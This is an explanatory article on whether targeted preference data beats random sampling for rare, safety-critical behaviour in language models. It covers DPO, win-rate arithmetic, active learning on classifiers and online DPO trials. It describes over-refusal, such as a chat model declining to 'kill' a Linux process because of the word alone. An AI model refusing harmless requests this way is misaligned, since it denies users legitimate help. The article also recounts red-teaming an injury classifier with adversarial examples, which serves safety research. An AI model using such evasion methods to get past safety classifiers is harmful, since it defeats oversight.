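# Does targeted preference data matter mainly for rare, safety-critical behaviour?

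## Preference data, average scores and rare cases

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude first learn to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then train them to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Much of this later training uses preference data, in which a person or another AI model has marked the better of two responses to the same prompt. Each judgement requires money or computing time, so developers have to decide which comparisons to collect. They can pick from their prompts at random (random sampling) or choose by topic, difficulty, the model's uncertainty or its known failures (targeted selection).

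Choosing preference data deliberately may not be worth the extra effort. Oh, Lee and colleagues found in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) that random sampling is hard to beat on average scores. But an average can hide how a model responds to unusual prompts, and some of the behaviour developers care about most, such as refusing to help build a weapon, comes up mostly in response to those prompts.

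### How models learn from comparisons

A preference pair consists of one prompt, two responses and a label for the better response. In an ordinary pair, the prompt might ask why the sky is blue. One response is a short paragraph explaining that air scatters blue light more than red, the other is a page of jargon containing the same fact, and the annotator marks the short one as better. In a dangerous pair, the prompt might ask for an email that will trick people into giving up their bank details. One response is a refusal with an offer to explain how to spot such emails, the other is the email itself, and the annotator marks the refusal as better. Both pairs have the same format and the training algorithm handles them identically, although a mistake on the bank-details prompt does far more damage.

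Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response in a preference pair is often not correct in any absolute sense, just better than the alternative. A pair can therefore teach a model whether to refuse a request only if one response refuses and the other complies. If both responses contain a fraudulent email, the model can learn only which email is better, and if both decline, it can learn only a better way of declining.

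A demonstration is simpler because it pairs a prompt with a single example answer to imitate. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to give that answer a higher probability, word by word. The model gets no example of what to avoid. Demonstrations can also be expensive to collect, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an expert one.

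Developers use preference pairs in two main ways. The older way starts with a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Developers usually assume that an annotator prefers response A to response B with probability σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the data as likely as possible. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A reward model trained on few dangerous prompts has to extrapolate when it scores responses to them.

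Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_{\text{better}} - g_{\text{worse}})\big), \quad \text{where } g = \log \frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{start}}}$$

Here p_now is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, p_start is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it, and β is a constant that controls how close the model stays to that copy. For each response in the pair, g measures how much training has raised or lowered its probability. The loss falls as g for the preferred response rises relative to g for the other. At the start the two models are identical, so both values of g are zero and every pair has the same loss, about 0.69.

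After that, pairs begin to differ in how much they change the model. A pair produces almost no further change if the model has already moved a long way towards the right response, and a large change if it has moved the wrong way. Part of the appeal of targeted selection is that it can avoid paying for labels on pairs that will barely change the model.

### What a win-rate measures

A win-rate is the share of test prompts on which a judge picks the tested model's response over another model's. The judge can be a person, a reward model or a language model. The other model is often an earlier version of the tested one. Oh and colleagues, for example, compare each model with itself before preference training.

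In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) define the win-rate as an average over the prompts, the model's possible responses and the opponent's possible responses. Each case counts in proportion to how often it occurs, a property they call prevalence-consistency. They prove that the only measures consistent with both the preferences and these frequencies are forms of win-rate.

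That weighting by frequency hides changes in rare cases. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and a model goes from losing every comparison on dangerous prompts to winning every one. Its win-rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, despite the enormous improvement in safety. On a test of 1,000 prompts, chance alone typically shifts a win-rate near 50% by about 1.6 points, so the improvement would go unnoticed. A random test of 500 prompts would have about a 61% chance of containing no dangerous prompt at all. The win-rate also counts every lost comparison equally, whether the model wrote a dull poem or a working recipe for poison.

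The win-rate can still be useful here, because the person running the test chooses the prompts and can compute it on dangerous prompts alone. More often, researchers report an unsafe-response rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. Papers also call this the violation rate or attack success rate.

### Three choices that go by the name of targeting

"Targeted data" can refer to a decision about how much of the budget to spend on safety, which prompts to use, or which responses to compare for a given prompt. A good deal of confusion comes from treating these as the same decision.

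The safety share is the fraction of the training data that concerns safety. A developer with money for 100,000 labels might spend 2,000 of them on dangerous prompts, or 20,000. *MOSAIC* (2026), a method for adjusting the mix of fine-tuning data, treats this as the division of a fixed budget among competing aims, because extra safety data can reduce harmful answers while making the model refuse more harmless requests. (The data in that case are demonstrations, and results on demonstrations may not hold for preference pairs.)

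After setting the share of safety prompts, an experimenter still has to choose which prompts to include. Two thousand safety prompts could all be blunt requests for bomb instructions, or they could also include disguised requests, requests in other languages, and harmless questions that sound alarming. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* that setting shares and selecting examples can each do things the other cannot. Changing a category's share affects all its examples together, so it cannot single out one useful prompt. Selecting a subset of examples and weighting them equally cannot make every safety example count double while keeping the whole dataset. To study the share alone, an experimenter can therefore draw examples at random within each category. *CALIBUDGET* (2026), a method for dividing a training budget among data sources, uses this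 control.

Developers also have to choose which pairs of responses to label. Eight responses to one prompt make 28 possible pairs, and a developer may be able to afford labels for only one or two. Responses are cheap to generate and human labels are expensive, so *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) suggests generating a large pool and paying for labels on only the most informative pairs.

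Active preference learning uses the current model's own scores to choose what to label next, and it can select both prompts and response pairs. The procedure in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) draws a large random batch of prompts and keeps those on which the model's answers are most uncertain. It then generates two responses to each and keeps the pairs with the largest gaps between the model's implied scores. Those pairs are labelled, the model trains on the results, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out. A wide gap means that the model is confident about which response is better, and labelling these pairs is meant to expose cases where it is confidently wrong.

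Evidence on one of these choices may not apply to the others. An experiment that raises the safety share from zero to 5% with random safety prompts does not show whether carefully chosen prompts would have done better. An experiment on pair choice with a pool of everyday prompts provides little evidence about safety, since no way of choosing pairs can supply a dangerous prompt that the pool lacks. A prompt's topic is also an unreliable guide to what a model will learn from it. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the open model of the same name, reports that the mix of prompt topics did not consistently match the contrast between paired responses, or the gains on tests of the same topics.

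### Two kinds of rarity

A case can be rare because users seldom send the prompt or because the model seldom gives the bad response. Very few users ask how to culture a dangerous pathogen, so a random sample of 10,000 user prompts may well contain no such request. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so a model may refuse the same request hundreds of times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two separate axes of safety, one for the inputs that lead to harm and one for the spread of outputs from a single input. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a given prompt produces a given behaviour.

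The overall rate of harmful answers is the share of prompts that are dangerous multiplied by the share of those that the model answers harmfully. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the model gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 of those, harm occurs once in a million prompts. Even at that rate, as Angell and colleagues observe, a service with a million queries a day would produce about one harmful answer daily, and people send language models billions of queries a day.

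Rare prompts and rare bad responses also call for different data. When prompts are rare, developers have to find or write more of them, which is a matter of safety share and prompt choice. When bad responses are rare, more prompts of the same kind help much less, and the problem is pair choice. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request once in 1,000 tries, and a developer generates two responses for each such request. Only about one pair in 500 will contain both a refusal and a harmful answer, and nearly all the rest will contain two refusals. The developer would have to generate many more responses and pick out the harmful ones, or produce harmful responses on purpose, for example with a less safe model.

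### Refusal, false refusal and honesty

Refusal of dangerous requests is the obvious behaviour to test, but a model can reach an unsafe-response rate of zero by refusing everything. Researchers therefore also need to measure false refusal, which is declining a harmless request. Many papers call this over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (2024), a set of test prompts for it, gives the common definition: the model refuses even though a safe and plausible answer is possible.

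Lambert gives a well-known example from early chat models. A user asks how to kill a Linux process (stop a program), and the word "kill" leads the model to decline to harm processes "or any other living being". According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), such refusals occur because safety data often pair harmful prompts with stock refusal phrases, and the model learns to associate those phrases with surface features of the prompts. The same features in a harmless prompt can then trigger a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) likewise describes false refusals as a reaction to superficial similarity. The hardest cases are borderline prompts, which look dangerous but are harmless, or the reverse. In one *OR-Bench* example, the owner of a small shop asks about common shoplifting methods to watch for. The owner should get an answer, although a thief could ask the same question.

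(Refusals in a finished product are weaker evidence about training data than they seem. As Lambert notes, they also depend on the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the conversation, and on separate filters that screen what goes in and out.)

Honesty on unusual questions is a different problem. Suppose a user asks who was mayor of an obscure town in 1850, and one response gives an invented name fluently and confidently while another says the model doesn't know. An annotator with no time to check may well prefer the invented name, and Lambert warns that preference data can put too much weight on confidence and too little on accuracy or proper uncertainty. Common questions pose another problem. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of people believe a misconception, a model should know about it without asserting it half the time.

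Honesty is also less clearly a rare case than refusal is. Users almost never ask any particular odd question, but odd questions together could make up a fair part of what they ask. If so, random sampling would pick up plenty of them, and targeting might help less than it does for dangerous requests.

### The claim in two parts

The case for targeted preference data in safety comes down to two claims, which researchers can test separately:

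- **Average scores.** For the same labelling budget, targeted selection adds little to a model's win-rate compared with random sampling.
- **Rare cases.** For the same budget, targeted selection greatly reduces failures on rare cases, such as harmful answers to dangerous prompts or confident inventions on odd questions.

A gain in win-rate from targeted data would count against the claim about average scores only if it were larger than chance would explain and recurred across different models, judges and datasets. It would also have to exceed the gain from spending the same money on more random labels instead of on the computing needed to score and search for data. A tie supports the claim only if the test was large enough to detect a gain worth having.

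The claim about rare cases would fail if random sampling, with the same number of labels, did as well as targeting on a test with enough rare cases to show a difference. The claim would also be weaker if the benefit of targeting disappeared on dangerous prompts unlike those in the training data, or if false refusals rose as harmful answers fell, because a developer can get that result by making a model refuse more often across the board. A tie on an ordinary win-rate doesn't count against the claim because, as the arithmetic above shows, the win-rate would barely change either way.

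How to interpret a comparison with random sampling also depends on the pool from which the sample is drawn. If researchers sample at random from a collection of dangerous prompts, the data is already targeted. If clever selection then failed to beat the random sample, that would be evidence against clever prompt or pair selection, but it wouldn't show whether the dangerous prompts were worth the money spent on them.

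## Why random sampling misses rare cases: theory and tests on classifiers

Suppose a developer can afford to label 10,000 preference pairs and draws the prompts at random from everything users send. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, the developer will spend nearly all the money on ordinary requests and get about 10 dangerous prompts, though chance could easily make it 6 or 14.

Those 10 prompts also have to stand for every kind of dangerous request. Imagine that there are 100 kinds, from phishing emails to nerve agents, and that each turns up once in 100,000 prompts. The probability that the sample contains no example of one particular kind is

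$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

On average, then, the sample includes only 9 or 10 of the 100 kinds. To have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a particular kind, the developer would have to label about 300,000 random pairs.

Harmful content can be just as rare in real traffic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier to detect harmful text. The team found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. At those rates, 10,000 random prompts would contain about four that involve self-harm and one or two hateful threats, with an 18% chance of no hateful threats.

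Now suppose that training somehow succeeds anyway. Before it, the model ties with its opponent on every prompt, which gives a win-rate of 50% if a tie counts as half a win. Afterwards it wins on every dangerous prompt and nothing else changes. The win-rate rises by 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.05 percentage points. With n comparisons, the standard error of a win-rate near 50% (the typical size of its chance variation) is 0.5/√n. For the rise to reach two standard errors,

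$$2 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.0005, \quad \text{so } n = 4{,}000{,}000$$

The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the rarity, so detecting a change confined to one prompt in 10,000 would take 400 million. If only dangerous prompts are sampled, the same improvement raises the win-rate from 50% to 100%, and a dozen comparisons would be enough to detect it.

### How the cost of an error changes the best split

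The arithmetic above shows that random sampling supplies few dangerous prompts. Whether a developer should pay for more depends on how much each extra example helps and how much harm each error does.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, studied how to divide a fixed number of training examples among groups. They model the error on group g as

$$\text{error}_g \approx \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g^{\,p}} + \frac{\tau_g^2}{n^{\,q}} + \delta_g$$

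Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number from all groups. Only the group's own examples reduce the first term, any example reduces the second, and no amount of data reduces the third. The exponent p controls how fast the first term shrinks as the group's examples increase. If p is 0.5, for instance, quadrupling them halves the term.

Rolf and colleagues then work out which split gives the lowest average error when each group counts in proportion to its frequency, γ_g. The best share of the budget for each group is proportional to

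$$(\gamma_g\,\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}$$

Because the exponent is below 1, this formula gives rare groups a larger share of the labels than their share of the traffic. If dangerous and ordinary prompts are equally hard to learn and p is 0.5, dangerous prompts should get about 1% of the labels even though they make up 0.1% of the traffic. The first few examples in a group reduce its error far more than later ones, so moving some labels to a neglected group lowers even the plain average error.

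That calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If an error on a dangerous prompt is c times as bad as an ordinary one, the developer should minimise average harm, which means multiplying the frequency of dangerous prompts in the formula by c. The table applies this to the budget of 10,000 pairs, about 10 of which would have dangerous prompts under random sampling. The two values of p are close to the 0.5 that Rolf and colleagues fitted for photographs of animals and vehicles and the 0.2 they fitted for photographs of skin lesions in older patients.

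| Cost of an error on a dangerous prompt, relative to an ordinary one | Best number of dangerous pairs if p = 0.5 | Best number if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 440 | 210 |
| 100 | 1,770 | 1,280 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

In the bottom row, dangerous prompts are 1,000 times rarer and mistakes on them are 1,000 times worse, so the two groups matter equally and each gets half the budget. Nobody knows how much worse such mistakes really are, but for the most dangerous requests the factor is surely far above 10.

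These numbers are probably too high for a chat model, because the formula has no term for the false refusals that extra safety data can cause. The formula also covers only the safety share, so it doesn't help choose which 1,770 dangerous prompts to include.

The developer could instead reweight the random sample, counting each of its 10 dangerous pairs 100 times. But the result would depend heavily on which 10 turned up, and no weight could supply the 90 or so kinds that the sample missed. In tests on five datasets, Rolf and colleagues found that reweighting sometimes helped when a group was very small, but by less than a better split of the data between groups would have. They also found that the average loss hardly changed across a wide middle range of splits, while the losses of individual groups could change a great deal. An average score is therefore a poor guide to choosing a split,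 even for groups much less rare than dangerous prompts.

### When a few examples are enough

The same model also provides a good argument against targeting. If σ is zero for every group, the first term disappears and every split is equally good, as Rolf and colleagues prove. For refusal, this would mean that a language model trained to refuse phishing emails and nerve agents also refuses the other 98 kinds of dangerous request. This is plausible because a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about what is harmful and why, so preference training may only have to connect refusal to a concept it has already learned.

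Rolf and colleagues also work through an intermediate case, a simple prediction problem in which two groups share every parameter except one constant. Data from both groups help to estimate the shared parameters, and the extra error from the group's own constant falls as 1/n_g, so it is 90% lower with ten examples than with one. If refusal works like this, the 10 dangerous prompts in a random sample may be nearly enough, and the other 1,760 would be mostly unnecessary. They would be useful if each kind of dangerous request needs its own examples. Rolf and colleagues found both patterns in the datasets they fitted. For the photographs of animals and vehicles, a group's error fell almost entirely because of its own examples, while for book reviews the total amount of data mattered more.

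A model can also generalise wrongly from a few examples. An early version of OpenAI's classifier sometimes flagged the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful. Markov and colleagues traced this to the training data, where annotators had marked 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase as undesired. The classifier had apparently learned to react to the phrase itself rather than to hatred, much as some chat models refuse harmless requests containing the word "kill". To correct such errors, the OpenAI team wrote template sentences that applied the same insult sometimes to a group of people and sometimes to an object, such as a black blanket. This improved the detection of hateful content, and a random sample of user prompts would have contained few such contrasts.

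### What uncertainty-based selection cannot find

Active learning is meant to find useful examples without anyone knowing in advance what they are. The most common method is to label the examples whose labels the current model predicts with least confidence. For a classifier that outputs the probability that a text is harmful, these are the texts with probabilities closest to 50%.

The method can select only from the prompts it scores. If the developer scores 50,000 random prompts, a kind of request that occurs once in 100,000 has about a 61% chance of being absent. With 500,000 prompts, the chance falls below 1%. Scoring takes computing time but no human labels, so enlarging the pool is often an easy remedy. It doesn't work for the rarest requests, however. A kind that occurs once in 10 million prompts would still be absent from a pool of 500,000 about 95% of the time, so someone would have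 to write examples of it.

A method that selects cases by the model's uncertainty can also miss a case in the pool because the model is confidently wrong about it. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* illustrates this with photographs of cats, where a person checks a photograph only if the model is unsure whether it shows a cat. Similarly, a chat model might confidently treat a disguised request for a poison recipe as an ordinary chemistry question and answer it. Its uncertainty would be low, so the method would skip the prompt in every round.

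Muldrew and colleagues' procedure for active preference learning helps expose confident errors by selecting pairs with wide gaps between the model's implied scores for labelling. But it first discards the prompts on which the model's answers are least uncertain, and the disguised request could be among them. Random sampling doesn't have this bias, but it picks confidently mishandled prompts only as often as they occur, so it almost never picks rare ones.

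### How classifiers differ from preference training

Researchers have tested these ideas on classifiers for much longer than on chat models, because it is easy to check whether a classifier has labelled a text correctly. The results apply most directly to reward models, which also score texts, and less well to chat models.

A classifier can learn from a rare hateful comment once a developer has found it and an annotator has marked it as hateful. In preference training, the developer needs both the rare prompt and a pair of responses to it that differ in the right way.

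A classifier also gives the same text the same score each time, whereas a chat model's responses vary. And developers can make a finished classifier stricter by lowering the score at which it flags text, but a chat model has no such threshold to adjust.

Most of the classifiers in the experiments below are also much smaller than current chat models, with a few hundred million parameters or fewer. Larger models may need fewer examples of each kind of danger, so these experiments could exaggerate the value of targeting.

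### Hand-chosen data and adaptive selection

Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, tested data selection on classes far rarer than dangerous prompts. In one task, the classifier had to find pairs of Quora questions that meant the same thing, and only about one pair in 190,000 in the test data matched. In the other, it had to find sentences that answered a question, and only about one question-sentence pair in 57,000 matched.

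The creators of the original datasets knew that random sampling would almost never find a match, so they had picked likely candidates by rules of thumb. In the Quora training data, about half the pairs were matches. Standard classifiers trained on this hand-chosen data did fairly well on test data chosen in the same way, but very badly on the full set of possible pairs. Their average precision was at most 2.4% on either task. (Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real matches. Average precision is its average as the classifier goes from flagging only its surest cases to flagging all the real ones, and a perfect classifier scores 100%.)

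Many of the mistakes were surprisingly crude. One classifier matched a question about where limestone forms with a sentence about caves in glaciers. All the non-matches in its training data came from articles that were probably relevant to the question, so it never learned to reject a sentence on an unrelated subject.

Mussmann and colleagues then let the classifier guide the choice of data:

1. They used BERT, an early language model, to turn each question or sentence into a list of numbers, and labelled the 2,048 pairs whose numbers were most alike.
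2. They trained a classifier on those labels.
3. They searched the billions of possible pairs for similar ones and labelled those that the classifier was least sure about.
4. They retrained it and repeated the search, for 10 rounds on the Quora task and 4 on the other.

The result was an average precision of 32.5% on Quora questions and 20.1% on the sentence task. But the comparison with 2.4% is misleading, because the new classifier also had a different design. Mussmann and colleagues tested the same design on other training data as well:

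| Training data | Quora questions | Questions and sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Hand-chosen pairs | 15.4% | 2.2% |
| Most similar pairs, chosen once | 25.1% | 8.2% |
| Every known match, plus random non-matches | 22.2% | 9.1% |
| Pairs the classifier was unsure about, chosen in rounds | 32.5% | 20.1% |

On the Quora task, much of the improvement comes from the new design, which raises the score on hand-chosen data from 2.4% to 15.4%. Adaptive selection then roughly doubles that score. On the sentence task, nearly all the gain comes from the data.

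Random sampling found only one match in 232,100 labels on the Quora task, as poor a result as the arithmetic predicts, while uncertainty-based selection found 87,594. The number of matches doesn't fully explain the difference in performance, because a classifier trained on every known match still did worse than one trained with adaptive selection. Adaptive selection also found more useful non-matches, which are pairs the classifier might mistake for matches.

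(Mussmann and colleagues simulated the labelling with existing data and treated unmarked pairs as non-matches, which was sometimes wrong. When they checked a sample of the Quora pairs by hand, the precision estimates rose for both hand-chosen and adaptive data, and adaptive data stayed well ahead.)

The hand-chosen data was badly targeted because its creators concentrated on finding matches and left out most ordinary non-matches. A developer who collects only dangerous prompts with refusals makes a similar mistake, since the training data then contains no harmless requests that the model should answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that random sampling fails when a class is extremely rare, but also that targeting can fail when people misjudge which examples the model needs.

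### Finding harmful text in real traffic

OpenAI's work on its moderation classifier is closer to the problem of dangerous prompts. Markov and colleagues began with 6,000 labelled examples from public data and compared two ways of adding more from real traffic. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 texts and labelled about 2,000 of them. They chose these texts at random in one run, and in the other they combined random texts with ones the classifier had classified as harmful or had scored with low confidence.

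Only 3.4% of the random texts contained anything undesired, compared with about 40% of the others. For hateful threats, the rate rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, so a batch of 2,000 labels would contain about 13 examples instead of perhaps one. After three rounds, the classifier trained on the mixed selection performed better in all eight categories of harmful text, although Markov and colleagues ran each method only once.

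The mixture avoids some of the weaknesses of relying on uncertainty alone, because it includes a random portion and texts that the classifier is confident are harmful. But it can only select texts that are already in the pool. Some categories still had very few examples after several rounds, so the team had to generate more with a language model. They had done the same for self-harm at the start, because they could find hardly any suitable public data.

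### Swapping random examples for adversarial ones

Finding more harmful text doesn't necessarily prevent the worst failures. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at the research organisation Redwood Research tried to prevent them directly. They trained a classifier to reject computer-written story continuations in which a character got hurt, and counted any such continuation it let through as a catastrophic failure.

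Every version of the classifier trained on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. The first version used excerpts from a collection of fan fiction. For later versions, the team replaced a random selection of these with adversarial examples, which were created to fool the classifier. Contractors wrote 1,492 of these by hand, and a language model produced another 12,514 by paraphrasing earlier ones. Contractors wrote the last 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements. Together, the adversarial examples replaced about 11% of the training data. Because the total stayed fixed, the experiment tests whether adversarial examples help more than the ordinary ones they replaced, which is the comparison needed to make the case for targeted data.

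The adversarial data brought no benefit on an ordinary test, but it made failures clearly harder to find. On 2,447 injurious excerpts, the first and last versions of the classifier each missed two, and one version in between missed three. Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the first version and 26 minutes in the last. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44.

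There are two reasons to be cautious about this apparently strong support for the claim about rare cases. First, the experiment compares adversarial examples with ordinary data that was already partly targeted. Ziegler and colleagues had picked stories likely to involve injuries, so 10% of the excerpts contained an injury, compared with 2.4% in the ordinary test. Second, the classifiers used extremely strict thresholds and rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts. That was acceptable for a program that could write another continuation, but a chat model that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be of little use.

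Ziegler later took a much less favourable view. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, posted under the username dmz (2022), he reported that adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random excerpts and that glaring failures remained. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a colleague produced a continuation in which a man's eyes exploded and he died instantly. The classifier assigned it a 0.10% probability of injury.

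Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' examples, without becoming more reliable elsewhere. The contractors had also written mostly borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody had died the day before, because the team had asked them to push the classifier's score as low as possible. The training data therefore contained few disguised descriptions of blatant injuries, which is probably why those still got through. If Ziegler is right, the doubling of search time is evidence of better protection mainly against one style of attack. dmz thought that larger models and more frequent retraining might have produced better results, so the project doesn't show that the approach can't work.

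### Recent work on rare classes

Newer research has reduced the number of labels that some of these methods need. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), a summary of work at Google, reports that having experts label only the most confusing cases cut training data by a factor of up to 10,000, though the saving may come from better labels as well as better selection.

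Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, used a large pretrained model to help a smaller classifier choose which examples to label. When the two models together are confident about an example, the method uses the large model's answer as the label. People label examples only from the rest. Zhang and colleagues report that the method needs less than half as many labels as the best earlier method.

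Their detailed results are more uneven. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight however rare it is. On one imbalanced set of photographs, with labels for 10% of the data, the new method scored about 80%, compared with 73% for the best older method and 68% for random sampling. But the large model alone had already scored 80%. On an imbalanced set of news articles, where the large model alone scored only 27%, the new method scored 68%, little better than random sampling at 66% and well behind an older method at 76%. A large model's knowledge seems to help most with classes that it can already recognise. Even a method designed for imbalanced data can do much worse than random sampling. One such method, DIRECT, scored 63% on a set of questions where random sampling scored 83%.

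Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, examined which rare cases a classifier learns to find. They compared random sampling with eight active learning methods in tasks where the target class made up about 1% of the texts. In one task, the target was hate speech against religious groups. The classifier started with 50 examples of it, all directed at Muslims, and 50 texts from outside the target class. This imitates a common situation in which a developer finds the first examples by keyword search and gets only one kind. Each method then chose 1,000 more comments to label, over 10 rounds. Silcock and Löwe measured how much of the hate speech against other religious groups the final classifier recognised, averaged over 25 runs.

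The classifier recognised 17% of it with random sampling and only 2% with the standard uncertainty-based method. The best method, discriminative active learning, reached 55%. This method trains a second classifier to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones, then selects the texts that look least like those already labelled. It ignores the main classifier's predictions, so it can still select texts that the main classifier has confidently misclassified.

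In line with the theory, Silcock and Löwe say the uncertainty-based method failed because the classifier confidently misclassified hate speech against other groups, so the method rarely chose it. Their figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The method still found about 27 examples of hate speech against the missing groups, whereas 1,000 random comments would contain about eight. The final classifier also recognised only 10% of hate speech against Muslims, compared with 49% after random sampling, even though it had started with 50 examples of hate speech against Muslims. Labelling so many comments that the classifier was unsure about seems to have made it worse at recognising hate speech in general.

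The results were quite different on a second task, which used news articles. The classifier started with examples of world news and had to learn that sports articles also belonged to the target class. With every active method, it ended up recognising 86% to 91% of the sports articles, compared with 56% with random sampling. Sports articles are easy to tell from business and technology news once a classifier has seen a few. Refusal could resemble this task if a model already has a clear concept of a dangerous request, or it could resemble the hate speech task if disguised and borderline requests are hard to separate from harmless ones.

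Even with the best method, more than four in five of the comments that the classifier flagged as hate speech were false alarms. The test also contained only 63 comments directed at the missing groups, and all the experiments used one small classifier. But the differences between methods were large, and they were mostly not visible in the usual summary score, F1, which combines precision with the share of the target class that a classifier finds. Random sampling scored 0.13 and discriminative active learning 0.16, and neither score was significantly worse than the best method's. Yet one of these two methods produced a classifier that recognised three times as much of the hate speech directed at the missing groups as the other's did.

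## Trials of targeted selection against random sampling on average scores

Researchers who train chat models usually compare ways of choosing data by a single summary score, which can hide differences between them, as the F1 score did for classifiers in the hate speech task. The evidence on such scores is mixed. Oh and colleagues found that choosing pairs by the model's uncertainty mostly did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did much worse. Other teams report gains, some large. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the source of the responses, the rule for choosing pairs and the training algorithm.

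### Random and active selection in online DPO

Oh and colleagues used online DPO, in which the model learns from responses it has just written itself. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses in its dataset and kept a frozen copy. Then they repeated this loop for 625 training steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts at random.
2. Have the current model write several responses to each prompt.
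3. Choose which pairs of responses to label, either at random or with an active rule.
4. Have an AI judge mark the better response in each chosen pair.
5. Update the model on the labelled pairs with the DPO loss.

The prompts, the starting model and the number of labels stayed the same, so only step 3 differed between the two methods.

The active rule adapts the procedure that Muldrew and colleagues proposed. It first ranks prompts by an estimate of the model's uncertainty (its entropy):

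$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p_{\text{now}}(y_m \mid x)$$

Here y₁ to y_M are the model's M responses to prompt x. A prompt scores high if the model gave each response a low probability, so it could easily have written something else. Among the top prompts, the rule then picks the response pairs with the largest margin, which is the gap between the model's implied scores for the two responses. The margin is |β(g₁ − g₂)|, where g is the same quantity as in the DPO loss.

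As a side effect, the entropy formula tends to rank prompts that draw long answers above prompts that draw a one-line refusal, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over all its words.

Oh and colleagues ran the comparison on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following, with 10,000 pairs for each. The harmlessness and helpfulness pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences, and the instruction-following pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public collection with AI labels. The four models were small, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B). The judges were a deliberately weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one meant for safety (Beaver) and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. They ran each combination of judge, model and method three times with different random seeds.

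They reported the win-rate against the same model before DPO and the change in average accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The accuracy tests were included to catch damage that the win-rate might miss. The table gives half of the harmlessness results.

| Judge | Model | Win-rate, random | Win-rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
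| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Skywork | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |

On harmlessness, each method had the higher win-rate in six of the 12 combinations of judge and model. Across all three datasets, random sampling had the higher win-rate in 17 of 27. Many of the gaps are small, but in the first row active selection clearly lost, by almost 19 percentage points. Repeated runs of each method there differed by only about one point, so chance can't explain the gap.

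Active selection also did badly on UltraFeedback with the full GPT-5 as judge. Against the model before DPO, Qwen2.5-7B reached a win-rate of 54.7% when trained on random pairs and 49.0% when trained on actively selected ones, so DPO on the active pairs brought no improvement by this measure.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random sampling does well because the model's own responses are already good training data and a pretrained model needs only slight adjustment. That could explain why targeted selection would do no better than random sampling, but not why it would score 19 points lower.

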